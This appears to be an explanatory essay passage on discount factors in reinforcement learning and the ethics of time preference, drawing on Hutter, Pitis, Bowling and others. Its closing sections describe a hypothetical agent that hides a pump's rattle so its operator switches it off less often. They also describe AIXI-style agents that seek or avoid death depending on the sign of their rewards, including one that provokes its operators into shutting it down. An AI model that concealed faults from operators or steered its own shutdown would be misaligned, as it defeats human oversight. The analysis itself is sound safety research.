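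The effect is easiest to see with the nearly identical weights 1/(k(k+1)). From age *k* onwards they add up to exactly 1/k, and from age 2*k* onwards to half of that. Half the weight remaining at age *k* therefore falls within the next *k* steps, so the agent's effective horizon equals its age. Hutter finds this appealing partly because people of age *k* seldom seem to plan more than about *k* years ahead.

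| Weight at age *k* | Effective horizon at age 100 | At age 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 up to age 20,000, then 0 | about 9,950 | about 5,000 |
| 0.99ᵏ | 69 | 69 |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 100 | 10,000 |
| $1/k^{1.5}$ | about 300 | about 30,000 |
| $1/(k \ln^2 k)$ | about 10,000 | about 100 million |

A growing horizon helps an agent that has to learn. Suppose it can choose between two machines with unknown payoffs. With a constant γ, an unlucky start can make further tests of the better machine seem not worthwhile within the short time the agent cares about, and it may then use the worse one forever. If the horizon keeps growing, the agent eventually finds the test worthwhile. Hutter reports that growing horizons lead to optimal behaviour in the long run in such problems and in all finite decision problems where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

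The pump agent also changes its behaviour with age. Under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), overhauling a pump when the agent is *k* hours old has a benefit of 0.2*k* units and a cost of 10. If the agent must overhaul the pump now or never, it therefore accepts only after its first 50 hours. If it can choose the date, it waits until about hour 100, because until then it gains more by delaying the cost than it loses by going without the extra water.

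Whether this is reasonable depends on how the agent's age relates to its remaining running time. The weights 1/k² are exactly the survival function for a gamma prior with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. An agent with the weights 1/(k(k+1)) behaves as if it expected to run for about as long as it already has. This assumption may suit a designer who has no records of earlier agents, but it is wrong for machinery that wears out or a plant that will close on a known date.

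Hutter argues that these weights need no time scale chosen in advance, which is largely true. At the age of one day the agent looks about one day ahead, whether its steps last an hour or a minute. With the same constant γ, switching from hour-long to minute-long steps would shorten the horizon from hours to minutes. The exception is the start of the run, where half of the total weight falls on the first step, so a new agent is extremely short-sighted. A designer can prevent this by starting the count at *k* = 1,000 instead of 1, but that number is itself a time scale the designer has to choose. The weights also fall too slowly to prevent every case of endless postponement. If Pollock's wine is worth k² units at age *k*, an agent with weights 1/(k(k+1)) never drinks it, whereas an agent with any constant γ below 1 eventually would.

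#### When averages and discounted values agree

Hutter also proves a surprisingly general link between the two ways of judging an endless run. He compares the average reward from the beginning up to step *m*, as *m* grows, with the normalised discounted value

$$V_k = \frac{w_k r_k + w_{k+1} r_{k+1} + \dots}{w_k + w_{k+1} + \dots}$$

of the rewards still to come, as the age *k* grows. If both approach a limit, the limits are equal. This holds for any bounded rewards and any weights that never increase and have a finite sum. It makes no assumption that the agent can recover from mistakes or observe its whole situation.

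The condition that both limits exist excludes some very simple cases. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, their average approaches 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value switches between 0.53 and 0.47, depending on whether the next reward is 1 or 0. With weights of 1/k², the discounted value settles at 0.5, because the agent averages over more of the sequence as it ages.

The discounted value can also converge when the average reward does not. Suppose the agent gets one reward of 1, then two of 0, four of 1, eight of 0 and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The average swings between one third and two thirds forever. With the weights $1/(k \ln^2 k)$, the discounted value approaches 0.5 because the effective horizon grows faster than the runs. If the effective horizon grows in proportion to age, as with $1/k^2$, either both limits exist or neither does.

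The weights must not increase, because a list that gave every second step zero weight could miss half of the rewards. The theorem also doesn't describe the early part of a run, which affects neither limit. It compares two measures of the same rewards, so it doesn't guarantee that agents with different objectives will choose the same actions.

### Leaving time preference to the rewards

In his 2003 paper Hutter preferred a different discount, whose horizon grows faster than any computable function. The weight at age *k* is $2^{-K(k)}$, where *K*(*k*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *k*. No program can calculate these weights exactly, so they are of theoretical interest only. But his reason for preferring them suggests that, if an agent is far-sighted enough, a designer who wants it to care less about later rewards can make those rewards smaller.

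Shane Legg and Hutter took this further in 2007 by proposing a definition of machine intelligence in which the agent adds up its rewards without any discount. Instead, they allow only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. An environment may give most of its reward early or late, or spread it evenly over a long period, and the agent has to adapt its patience accordingly. This avoids building a particular time preference into a measure meant to apply to all agents.

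For the designer of a single agent, planning without a discount mostly moves the choice of how fast rewards should shrink from the discount factor to the reward function. The water company can't give its agent a reward of 1 for every hour of good service forever, because the total would be infinite. It could give 0.01 in the first hour and multiply the reward by 0.99 every hour after that, but an agent that adds up these rewards behaves exactly like one with γ = 0.99 and a constant reward.

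A limit on total reward doesn't guarantee a best policy either. The agent that receives (k−1)/k for switching at step *k* can never collect more than 1 unit, so its environment meets Legg and Hutter's condition. Without a discount, the agent still has a reason to wait at every step.

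## What axioms of rational choice and ethics say about discounting

A designer who picks a discounted sum, an average or a plain total assumes that the formula matches what they want. Economists and computer scientists have also started from axioms, which are conditions that a rational person's preferences should meet, and proved which formulas fit such preferences. A designer who dislikes the resulting formula then knows which conditions they would have to reject.

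### Koopmans and the constant discount

The economist Tjalling Koopmans took this approach to endless streams of consumption. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple conditions imply impatience for broad classes of streams, although none of them mentions it. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a tidier version in which two conditions do most of the work:

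- *Independence*: trade-offs between today's outcome and tomorrow's don't depend on what comes afterwards.
- *Stationarity*: if two streams start with the same outcome, dropping it and moving everything else one step earlier doesn't change which stream is better.

Independence allows the value of a stream to be a sum with one term per step, and stationarity makes each step's weight the same fraction of the one before. Another condition keeps this fraction below 1 by requiring that a stream better than a constant one stay better when the constant replaces everything beyond some remote date. A person meets these and a few milder conditions exactly when they maximise an exponentially discounted sum. Koopmans' own axioms also implied that utility has an upper and a lower limit, which he had not foreseen. Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid this by not requiring the person to rank every conceivable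 stream.

Stationarity requires more than time consistency. Suppose the water plant closes after day 365 and its designer weights all days until then equally. The designer prefers 110 units on day 365 to 100 on day 364. If both rewards move one day later, the 110 units arrive after the closure, so the designer prefers the 100. This violates stationarity, yet the agent keeps to its plan because the weight on each date doesn't change. Koopmans' theorem assumes stationarity, so it gives this designer no reason to use a constant γ.

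### A discount that depends on the state and the action

Koopmans' streams also leave out chance, which matters to most agents. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, includes it by ranking prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with the policy that the agent follows from there. Pitis assumes that the ranking doesn't depend on the date or on how the agent reached the state, and adds seven axioms:

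1. No prospect is both better and worse than another.
2. If one prospect is no better than a second, and the second is no better than a third, then the first is no better than the third.
3. Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better.
4. No prospect is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it settles a choice.
5. Differences between policies that can never affect what happens don't matter.
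6. The agent ranks its future policies in the same way just before taking an action as just after, before it learns which state comes next.
7. Following a policy for *n* steps and then switching to another becomes as good as never switching, as *n* grows.

The first four are the usual axioms of expected utility. They imply that each prospect has a number, its utility, and that the value of a gamble is the average of the utilities it may yield. The sixth produces the discount. Before and after an action *a* in state *s*, the agent has two utility scales for its future policies, and both rank all gambles over those policies identically. Two such scales can differ only in their zero point and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Therefore

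$$U(s, a, \Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s',\Pi)\big],$$

where Π is the policy after the action and *s′* is the next state. The shift *R* acts as a reward, and the change of unit Γ acts as a discount factor. Nothing in the argument makes Γ the same for every state and action.

#### A preference that no constant γ can express

Pitis gives the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The table lists the values a designer might give several plans, next to the plans' values in a three-state problem with γ = 0.9 whose rewards match the designer's values in the first five rows.

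| Plan | Designer's utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 | 100 |
| Start in the middle, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start in the middle, wait one step, then jump | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, wait one step, then jump twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 | −30 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | −20 |

With a constant γ, the reward for each step of waiting must be 70 − 80γ on the middle path and 60 − 70γ on the high path. The middle path's reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so staying on the middle path forever has a higher value than staying on the high path forever at every γ below 1, although the designer prefers the high path by 50 units.

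State-dependent discounts remove the conflict. Pitis finds a solution in which each step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5, each step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875, and each step on the low path has a reward of 10 and a factor of 0.9. If each factor is the chance that a run survives the step, these preferences look ordinary, because the high path gives the most reward per step but ends half of the remaining runs at each step.

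On this reading, an engineer can restore a constant γ of 0.9 by adding a fourth state, "stopped", that pays nothing. The agent then has a 56% chance of surviving each step on the high path, since 0.56 × 0.9 ≈ 0.5. So Pitis's example shows that a constant γ fails for a given set of states, but adding states may fix it.

#### Factors above 1

A factor above 1 can't be a chance of survival, but the axioms allow it in places. Suppose that an agent trying to stay on the high path slips to the middle half of the time, and that the factor there is 1.2. If it jumps down to the low path after slipping, the utility *X* of its plan satisfies

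$$X = 25 + 1.2\,(0.5\,X + 0.5 \times 80), \qquad\text{so}\qquad X = 182.5.$$

The result is finite because a further step on the high path has a combined weight of only 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The seventh axiom requires this kind of discounting in the long run.

In earlier work, Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein limited the factor to 1. They assumed that every sequence of states and actions has a utility within fixed bounds, even one that repeats a single step forever. Pitis objects that many such sequences can't happen, and that a chess program needn't assign a utility to a game in which it plays the same opening move forever.

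#### Getting only the best policy right

Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one set of rewards makes every action's value equal its true utility when the agent acts optimally afterwards. The reward for an action is its utility minus γ times the expected utility of the next state, where both utilities assume optimal behaviour from then on. The cliff table uses these rewards, so its γ = 0.9 column is right for plans that end optimally and wrong for the other two plans.

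This matters if training doesn't find the best policy. An agent on the high path might discover the jump to the middle but not the jump to the low path. Under the constant-γ rewards, jumping once and staying in the middle is worth −20 and staying high is worth −30, so the agent jumps. But the designer's utility, calculated with Pitis's state-dependent discounts, falls from 50 to −2. The gap between value and utility vanishes as the policy approaches the best one, but Pitis warns that the rewards may rank inferior policies in the wrong order.

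An agent that learns about its running time by surviving doesn't meet Pitis's assumption that the date is irrelevant. Pitis's remedy is to include the relevant history in the state. With the agent's age *s* in the state, the hyperbola from an unknown hazard becomes the factor

$$\Gamma(s) = \frac{1+\kappa s}{1+\kappa(s+1)},$$

which rises from 0.83 on day 0 to 0.97 on day 30 if κ = 0.2. The framework therefore covers age-dependent patience, as long as the weights have a finite sum. It is less helpful for finding out what the weights should be. An agent only ever chooses between prospects that start from its current state, and Pitis admits that there is no obvious way for people to express preferences between the others.

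### Which axiom gives a discounted sum

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out which preferences make it true. The preferences are over finite histories (sequences of observations and actions) and gambles over them.

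The standard axioms of expected utility already give every history a utility. The reward for a step could then be the change in utility that the step brings, but that change may depend on everything that happened before. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Let *t* be a step and *t·A* the history *A* with that step placed in front. The axiom compares two gambles with the same odds, *p* = 1/(1+γ(*t*)). One yields *t·A* with probability *p* and *B* otherwise, while the other yields *t·B* with probability *p* and *A* otherwise. The axiom requires the two gambles to be equally good, whatever *A* and *B* are. In terms of utility, this says that

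$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big].$$

If *A* is better than *B* by 10 units and γ(*t*) = 0.9, then *A* is better by only 9 units after the step *t*. Letting *B* be the empty history, with a utility of zero, gives

$$u(t\cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A),$$

where *r*(*t*) is the utility of the step alone. Repeating this for each step of *A* produces a discounted sum. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form, with each γ(*t*) between 0 and 1, exactly when they satisfy all five axioms.

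The axiom already assumes the discount, so it can't be an independent reason to discount. An earlier condition by Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh avoids this by requiring only that placing the same step in front of two histories never changes which is better. The condition implies a factor γ(*t*), but this factor may exceed 1, as it may in Pitis's work.

Their stronger condition, additivity, forces γ = 1. It requires that in any gamble, if two histories share a beginning, replacing it with a different one changes no preference. Suppose someone prefers a half chance of gaining 10 units to a half chance of gaining 9.5. If an uneventful hour before the 10 units reduced their value to 9, and the 9.5 units came without delay, this person would switch. Additivity rules out such a switch, so the hour can't reduce the value of the 10 units.

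| Condition added to expected utility | What a shared first step does | Factor for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Never changes which continuation is better | Positive, may exceed 1 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Multiplies the difference between continuations by γ(*t*) | From 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | Leaves the difference unchanged | Exactly 1 |

No row in the table gives a constant γ below 1. To get one, the designer must also assume that every kind of step shrinks later differences by the same factor, and that assumption is hard to defend as a requirement of rationality.

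The water company values all hours of pumping equally, so its preferences satisfy additivity. Its agent may still maximise a discounted sum, because the chance of stopping determines how likely each history is. The preferences have γ = 1, and all the discounting comes from the survival function. For endless runs, Bowling and colleagues compare policies by a form of overtaking, so γ = 1 doesn't require the total reward to be finite.

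### Which axiom an objector could reject

Someone might reject the requirement that any two histories be comparable. A person may be unable to say how much mercy is worth a given loss of justice, which is different from finding the two histories equally good. An agent has to act anyway, so its designer will settle such questions, perhaps by accident.

Independence, the third axiom in Pitis's list, fails when the designer limits an average, for example if the company wants as much water as possible while spilling at most 10 litres on average.

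| Plan | Water | Average spill | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 80 | 14 | No |
| Half A, half C | 25 | 6 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 40 | 8 | Yes |

Plan C delivers nothing and spills 2 litres. The company prefers A to B, but mixing each with C reverses the preference. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained objectives can violate independence, and another to show that they can violate continuity. If such constraints are reasonable, they count against the hypothesis, because no single reward reproduces them in general.

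Temporal γ-indifference is easier to violate, but the violation is usually easier to fix. Suppose the company wants its two pumps to take turns. Running pump 1 today is better if pump 2 ran yesterday, and worse if pump 1 did. No γ(*t*) fits this preference, because a shared first step can weaken a preference between what follows but can't reverse it. Abel and colleagues had used a preference of this type, for different actions in two states, as a counterexample to the reward hypothesis. The conflict disappears if the designer lets the reward depend on which pump ran yesterday. The same fix works for some aversions to risk. For example, an agent penalized for variable totals may want a small reward after a lucky start and a large one after an unlucky start, so the reward has to depend on the start.

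None of these objections is specifically about time. Someone who thinks rewards matter less simply because they come later has to reject additivity, and whether they should is a moral question.

### The case against pure time preference

Pure time preference means giving less weight to later welfare merely because it is later. In a 1928 study of how much a nation should save, the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey called such discounting "ethically indefensible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) traces his view to the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who held that when a person lives can't affect the value of their happiness. Sidgwick made an exception for uncertainty about whether later people will exist and how present actions will affect them. Mogensen reports in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that moral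 philosophers broadly agree that the rate of pure time preference should be zero.

Much of the case against discounting appeals to impartiality. If one family needs clean water this year and a similar family will need it next year, the date seems no better a reason than race to favour one of them. Compounding also makes even a modest preference for the present extreme over long periods. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, saving one person from torture today outweighs saving 168 people from it a century from now.

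If the same weights also apply to the past, one person who lived 400 years ago counts for as much as about 800 million people today. An agent with these weights that saw any chance of influencing the past would have an enormous incentive to try. Few people who discount the future would accept weighting the past this way, which suggests that they are favouring their own time. A defender can answer that the weights cover only what the agent can still affect, but this answer works only as long as nobody can affect the past.

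A sharp cut-off causes a different problem. An agent that ignores everything after 1,000 years would accept a small benefit now in exchange for a disaster in year 1,001. People in year 1,000 would not want to live under such a threat, so an agent that cares about their wishes might prevent the disaster anyway. This safeguard is weak because it depends on what people happen to want at the cut-off.

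### Replies from economists and other critics

One reply points to interest rates. If people will pay back \$105 next year to have \$100 now, they seem to value the present more, and a planner who ignores this overrides their own judgement. But interest rates reflect more than pure time preference. In Ramsey's model, the rate at which a planner should discount consumption is

$$\rho = \delta + \sigma g,$$

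where δ is the rate of pure time preference, *g* is the growth rate of consumption and σ measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. If δ = 0, σ = 1.5 and consumption grows by 3.3% a year, ρ is 5%. With δ = 3%, σ = 1 and growth of 2%, it is also 5%. An interest rate of 5% therefore can't show that people care less about later welfare.

Another reply is to test low values of δ by the choices they imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this for a simple economy with a 5% return on investment, using the parameters of three studies of climate change.

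| Study | δ per year | σ | Share of output to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline (1992) | 0 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Nordhaus (1994) | 3% | 1 | 40% |
| Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 98% |

Saving 98% of output is absurd, however poor the country. The test counts less against a zero rate than it seems to, because the optimal share at δ = 0 is 1/σ. With σ = 3, a planner would save only 33%. Positive rates can fail such tests too. In a model with exhaustible resources, any constant positive δ drives consumption towards zero in the long run, whereas without discounting it can grow indefinitely. Koopmans concluded that nobody should fix δ before checking what it implies in a range of plausible economies.

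Mogensen suggests that the philosophers' consensus may neglect agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting, such as a parent's reasons to favour their own child. A generation might owe more to its children than to distant descendants. Derek Parfit had objected that such ties give no reason to discount grave harms. For example, a person may spend more on their own child's education than on a stranger's, but may not poison the stranger to pay for it.

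#### Whether an endless future forces a discount

The most ambitious reply is that some discount is unavoidable in an unbounded future. Part of the argument is that undiscounted sums diverge, but another part is moral. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* points out that without discounting, a planner could justify starving one generation to give every later one a tiny gain. Infinitely many such gains outweigh any finite loss, so on this view, counting all generations equally makes the welfare of any single generation negligible.

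Treating generations equally can also leave a planner with no best plan. Suppose infinitely many generations must share a cake that neither grows nor spoils. The planner can improve any unequal division by making it more even, but an equal division gives each generation nothing, which is the worst outcome.

Population growth makes the problem harder. Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, looked for the best path of saving in an economy with steady population growth. If the planner counts average welfare in each period, a best path exists at a discount rate of zero but not at any lower rate. If the planner instead counts every person equally and the population grows by 1% a year, the weight on average welfare also grows by 1% a year. That is a negative discount rate, so no best path exists unless the planner discounts each person's welfare by at least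 1% a year. Koopmans concluded that an open-ended future puts "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

These arguments don't show that later welfare matters less. Ramsey avoided them by measuring how far each period falls short of the best attainable state, which he called bliss. If the shortfalls shrink fast enough, their sum is finite and the planner can minimise it without discounting. The future may also end eventually, because of physics or bad luck. If its expected length is finite and welfare per period has an upper limit, weighting all periods equally gives a finite expected total.

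An undiscounted planner might still stake everything on even a tiny chance of an endless future, much as the discounting agent would stake everything on reaching the past. Planning for *T* years and letting *T* grow doesn't reliably help. In Hutter's example, an agent that works to earn holidays ends up working forever. The critics are right that an unlimited, undiscounted sum can't guide every choice, but a limit on total value or a different way of ranking futures might also solve the problem.

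### Discounting welfare and discounting for absence

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes discounting only for the chance that a catastrophe ends humanity's future. The essay *The discount rate is not zero*, which draws heavily on the book, points out that any rate above zero makes the expected value of the future far smaller than the value of an endless future. A rate based on this risk reflects how likely people are to exist at a given time, and doesn't require their welfare to count less because it comes later.

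Ord also notes that the catastrophe rate changes over time, and that this can matter more than its present level. At a constant risk of 0.2% a year, humanity would last another 500 years on average. If the risk fell to 0.001% a year after the first century, the average would be about 82,000 years. A constant γ based on today's risk would discount nearly all of that future to almost nothing.

An agent's designer faces the same distinction on a smaller scale. Suppose the pump agent has a hazard of 0.02 an hour and a pure time preference of 0.005 an hour, added by its designer. The weight on a reward after *t* hours is then $e^{-0.025t}$, so γ ≈ 0.975. The overhaul gains 7.9 units of discounted reward but loses 10, so the agent refuses it.

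If better hardware halves the hazard, the weight should become $e^{-0.015t}$. The overhaul then brings in 13.2 units, and the agent should accept it. An engineer who knows only that γ was 0.975 can't make this correction without also knowing how much of the discounting came from the hazard. Records of earlier runs can help estimate the hazard, but no record can settle whether later welfare deserves less weight.

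## When the agent can affect how long it runs

Records of earlier runs show how long agents lasted under the policies they followed. An agent with a new policy may run for more or less time, because people keep systems that perform well and replace those that don't. The survival weights derived so far are based on the assumption that the agent has no such influence on its running time.

### No single discount fits every policy

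Suppose the pump agent can run its pumps hard or gently. Running them hard earns 1 unit an hour, but the pumps rattle, and after each hour there is a 5% chance that the operator switches the agent off. Running them gently earns 0.8 units an hour, and the hourly chance of being switched off is 2%. The agent lasts 20 hours on average if it runs the pumps hard and 50 if it runs them gently, so the expected totals are 20 and 40 units.

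No constant γ below 1 ranks running gently above running hard, because it multiplies both hourly rewards by the same 1/(1−γ), and running hard has the higher hourly reward. An engineer who takes γ = 0.95 from the records of agents that ran hard calculates a value of 20 for running hard and 16 for running gently. With γ = 0.98, the values are 50 and 40.

Letting the discount depend on the action, as Pitis's axioms allow, solves the problem. Factors of 0.95 for running hard and 0.98 for running gently give the correct values of 20 and 40. The designer can get the same result by adding the switch-off to the agent's model as an event and leaving out the discount.

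However, this correction gives the agent a reason to influence the operator. Suppose that by giving up 0.1 units an hour, it can hide the rattle and lower the chance of a switch-off to 1% an hour. Running hard and hiding the rattle then earns 0.9 units an hour for an average of 100 hours, or 90 in total. An agent with a constant γ misjudges how long it will run, but it has no reason to hide the rattle, because it calculates as if its actions could not change the risk of stopping.

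The company may not want the agent to value its own running time at all, since the company loses nothing if the agent is switched off and an equally good program takes over at once.

### Adding a constant to every reward

When every run has the same length, adding a constant to every reward raises every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The same is true of an endless run with a constant γ, where adding *c* to every reward adds *c*/(1−γ) to every return.

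This no longer holds if policies differ in how long they run.

| Run | Total | After subtracting 0.2 per step | After subtracting 0.9 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.5 | 5 | 3 | −4 |
| Five steps at 0.8 | 4 | 3 | −0.5 |

The longer run scores higher with the original rewards, subtracting 0.2 makes the two tie, and subtracting more makes the shorter run score higher.

The reason is clear from a formula that Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, prove for runs that end with probability 1:

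$$\text{expected return} = \text{expected number of steps} \times \text{mean reward per step},$$

where the mean weights each state by how often the agent visits it. Subtracting *c* from every reward lowers the mean by *c*, so the return falls by *c* times the expected number of steps, and policies with long runs lose the most.

The designer of such an agent should therefore assign zero reward to a step that is worth exactly as much as having the agent off. If the machine could earn 0.3 units per step doing other work, the designer should subtract 0.3 from each step's reward. The ten-step run is then worth 2 and the five-step run 2.5.

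Designers often use this effect deliberately. In the mountain car problem, a standard test task, a weak car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Ribera Borrell and colleagues give the car a reward of −1 per step, minus a small penalty for accelerating, until it reaches the top. This favors reaching the top quickly. If the reward were +1 per step, the car would maximize its total reward by never getting there.

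### Correcting the policy gradient

Many learning algorithms adjust a policy in small steps along the policy gradient, the direction that raises expected return most steeply. They can estimate this direction from the agent's experience, making actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them.

Running times that depend on the policy might seem to require an extra term, since each adjustment also changes how long the agent runs. The method of Mandal and colleagues avoids the issue by letting chance fix each episode's length in advance. Ribera Borrell and colleagues prove that when an algorithm sums over whole runs, no extra term is necessary:

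$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{N} \nabla \log \pi(A_n \mid S_n)\; Q(S_n, A_n)\right].$$

Here *J* is the expected return, *N* is the random last step, and $\nabla \log \pi$ is the change in the policy's parameters that makes the chosen action more likely. *Q* is the expected total reward from that state and action until the run ends. *Q* already includes the action's effect on the running time, so an action that prolongs a rewarding run has a higher *Q*.

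Other algorithms draw individual states from a store of past experience and average over them. That average has lost the information about how long runs last, so the algorithm has to multiply it by the expected number of steps:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}[N+1]\;\times\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{states visited}}\big[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\; Q(s,a)\big].$$

An agent with a single state is enough to check this. It earns *r* at every step and then quits with probability *p*, which is its only parameter. It runs for 1/*p* steps on average, so its expected return is *r*/*p* and the true slope is −*r*/*p*². In the average over visited states, quitting has a *Q* of *r* and carrying on has a *Q* of *r* + *r*/*p*. Working this out gives −*r*/*p*, which is too small by exactly the missing factor of 1/*p*. (If *r* is negative, the slope is positive, and the algorithm teaches the agent to quit sooner.)

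Leaving out the factor doesn't change the direction of the gradient, so engineers have usually treated it as part of the learning rate, the setting that determines how large each adjustment is. But the factor changes as the policy improves. In the mountain car experiment, the expected run length fell from about 10,000 steps to about 100 during training, so without the factor, the learning rate relative to the true gradient was about 100 times higher at the end than at the start. A learning rate low enough to be safe at the end of training therefore makes learning very slow at the beginning.

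Ribera Borrell and colleagues compared the formulas on three tasks and searched for the best learning rate for each. The correct formulas did clearly better on the mountain car and learned faster with a two-jointed robot arm. They learned about twice as fast on a simulated molecule in 20 dimensions. These experiments used plain gradient steps to isolate the effect of the formula. Many engineers use optimisers that rescale every step automatically, which might remove part of the advantage. All three tasks also penalise the agent for each step, so runs get shorter during training. If runs grew longer instead, leaving out the factor would make learning slow down over time.

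### Death as missing probability

Correct formulas make it more important to set the zero point of the reward scale correctly, because they help the agent find whatever the rewards favour. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), examines what this means for AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives simpler programs more weight. No computer can run AIXI, but people can prove theorems about it.

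AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can sum to less than 1. After an action, for example, it might give probability 0.6 to a normal pressure reading and 0.3 to a low one, even though no other reading is possible. The missing 0.1 comes from programs that never produce another output. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

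"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" models an agent's chance of dying as the amount by which the probabilities of its possible next percepts fall short of one. The paper proves that every policy has the same value as it would in an environment where this missing probability leads to a permanent state with a reward of zero. AIXI therefore assigns death a value of zero by default, without anyone having chosen that value.

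#### Why the sign of the rewards matters

Death is the worst outcome for the agent if all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues prove this for a version of the agent that knows its environment. With non-negative rewards, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death if some other action has a value above zero. With negative rewards, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

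Between these extremes, the numbers decide. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an agent that can repeatedly choose between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a perilous one with a reward of 2. Each time it takes the perilous action, the run ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The weights on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth

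$$2\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18 + \dots\right) = \tfrac23.$$

With the original rewards, the agent plays safe. If the designer subtracts 1 from both rewards, playing safe is worth 0 and taking the risk is worth 1/3, so the agent takes the risk. Its rewards are still not negative, and it isn't seeking death, but it has nothing to lose by taking the risk. The agent switches once the designer subtracts more than 0.5.

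The designer can fix this by including a state for death and adding the same constant to its reward as to all the others. The agent's choices then no longer depend on the constant.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device. An agent that received only negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it could become more capable. They admit that such an agent would itself be dangerous. Any way of stopping would end its negative rewards, so if the easiest way is to provoke its operators into switching it off, it will do that. It would also be useless for any job that requires it to keep working after it has found a way to stop.

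#### Why the agent becomes more confident of surviving

AIXI learns from experience, but it can never experience its own death. Martin and colleagues compare its belief in the true, risky environment with its belief in a safe environment that makes the same predictions, except that the probability of death is redistributed among the possible observations. The ratio of the first belief to the second falls whenever the agent survives a risk, and it never rises. They prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step shrinks to zero, whatever the true chance is.

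Suppose an agent initially considers a 5% risk per hour and no risk at all equally likely. After it survives 100 hours, the odds that the environment is risky are 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 170, and the agent estimates its risk in the next hour at 0.03%. If the true risk is 5%, this estimate is too low by a factor of about 170.

This is the same update on survival that keeps a hyperbolic agent to its plan, and whether it is an error depends on the mix of environments in which agents start. Suppose an operator starts 500 agents in risky environments and 500 in safe ones. After 100 hours, about 3 of the risky group are left, so a survivor is right to be almost certain that its environment is safe. If all 1,000 environments are risky, about 6 agents survive, and each is badly overconfident that its environment is safe. An agent's own history looks the same in both cases, so it needs outside evidence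 to tell them apart, such as records of other agents that stopped.

An agent becomes convinced that it can't die only if it takes risks and survives them. In another of Martin and colleagues' examples, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never learns whether the cliff is deadly, and it may go on believing that the jump would kill it.

#### A doubt about the interpretation

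Nine years later, Wyeth and Hutter wrote that they knew of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with death. A program that stops producing output may simply be a poor predictor. On this reading, the missing 0.1 represents ignorance about what comes next.

An agent then needs a rule for acting under ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic rule, which assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, and every policy has the same value as under the death interpretation. If the lowest reward is above 0, the values differ. In the perilous environment, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every step, so the expected reward at step *t* is at least 1 + 2⁻ᵗ. The perilous action is then worth 4/3 and the safe action is still worth 1, so the agent chooses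 the perilous action.

The sign of the rewards also stops mattering under this rule. Subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the worst continuation too, so all policies lose the same amount. An agent with rewards between −1 and 0 no longer seeks to end its run, because ending it would mean expecting −1 at every later step. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies pessimism, and they leave open which rule would be better.

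Their doubt is about AIXI, not agents with a real off switch. If a simulator ends the pump agent's run and gives no reward afterwards, the agent's return counts being off as zero, whatever the missing probability in AIXI means. The lesson about the sign of the rewards is therefore better supported for ordinary agents than for AIXI, the ideal agent that inspired it.

### How many reward functions favour shutdown

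Each of these results starts from given rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) instead covers what happens across many reward functions. In its model, shutdown is a state the agent can enter but never leave. Like any other state, it has its own reward, which the agent then collects forever, so adding a constant to all rewards has no effect.

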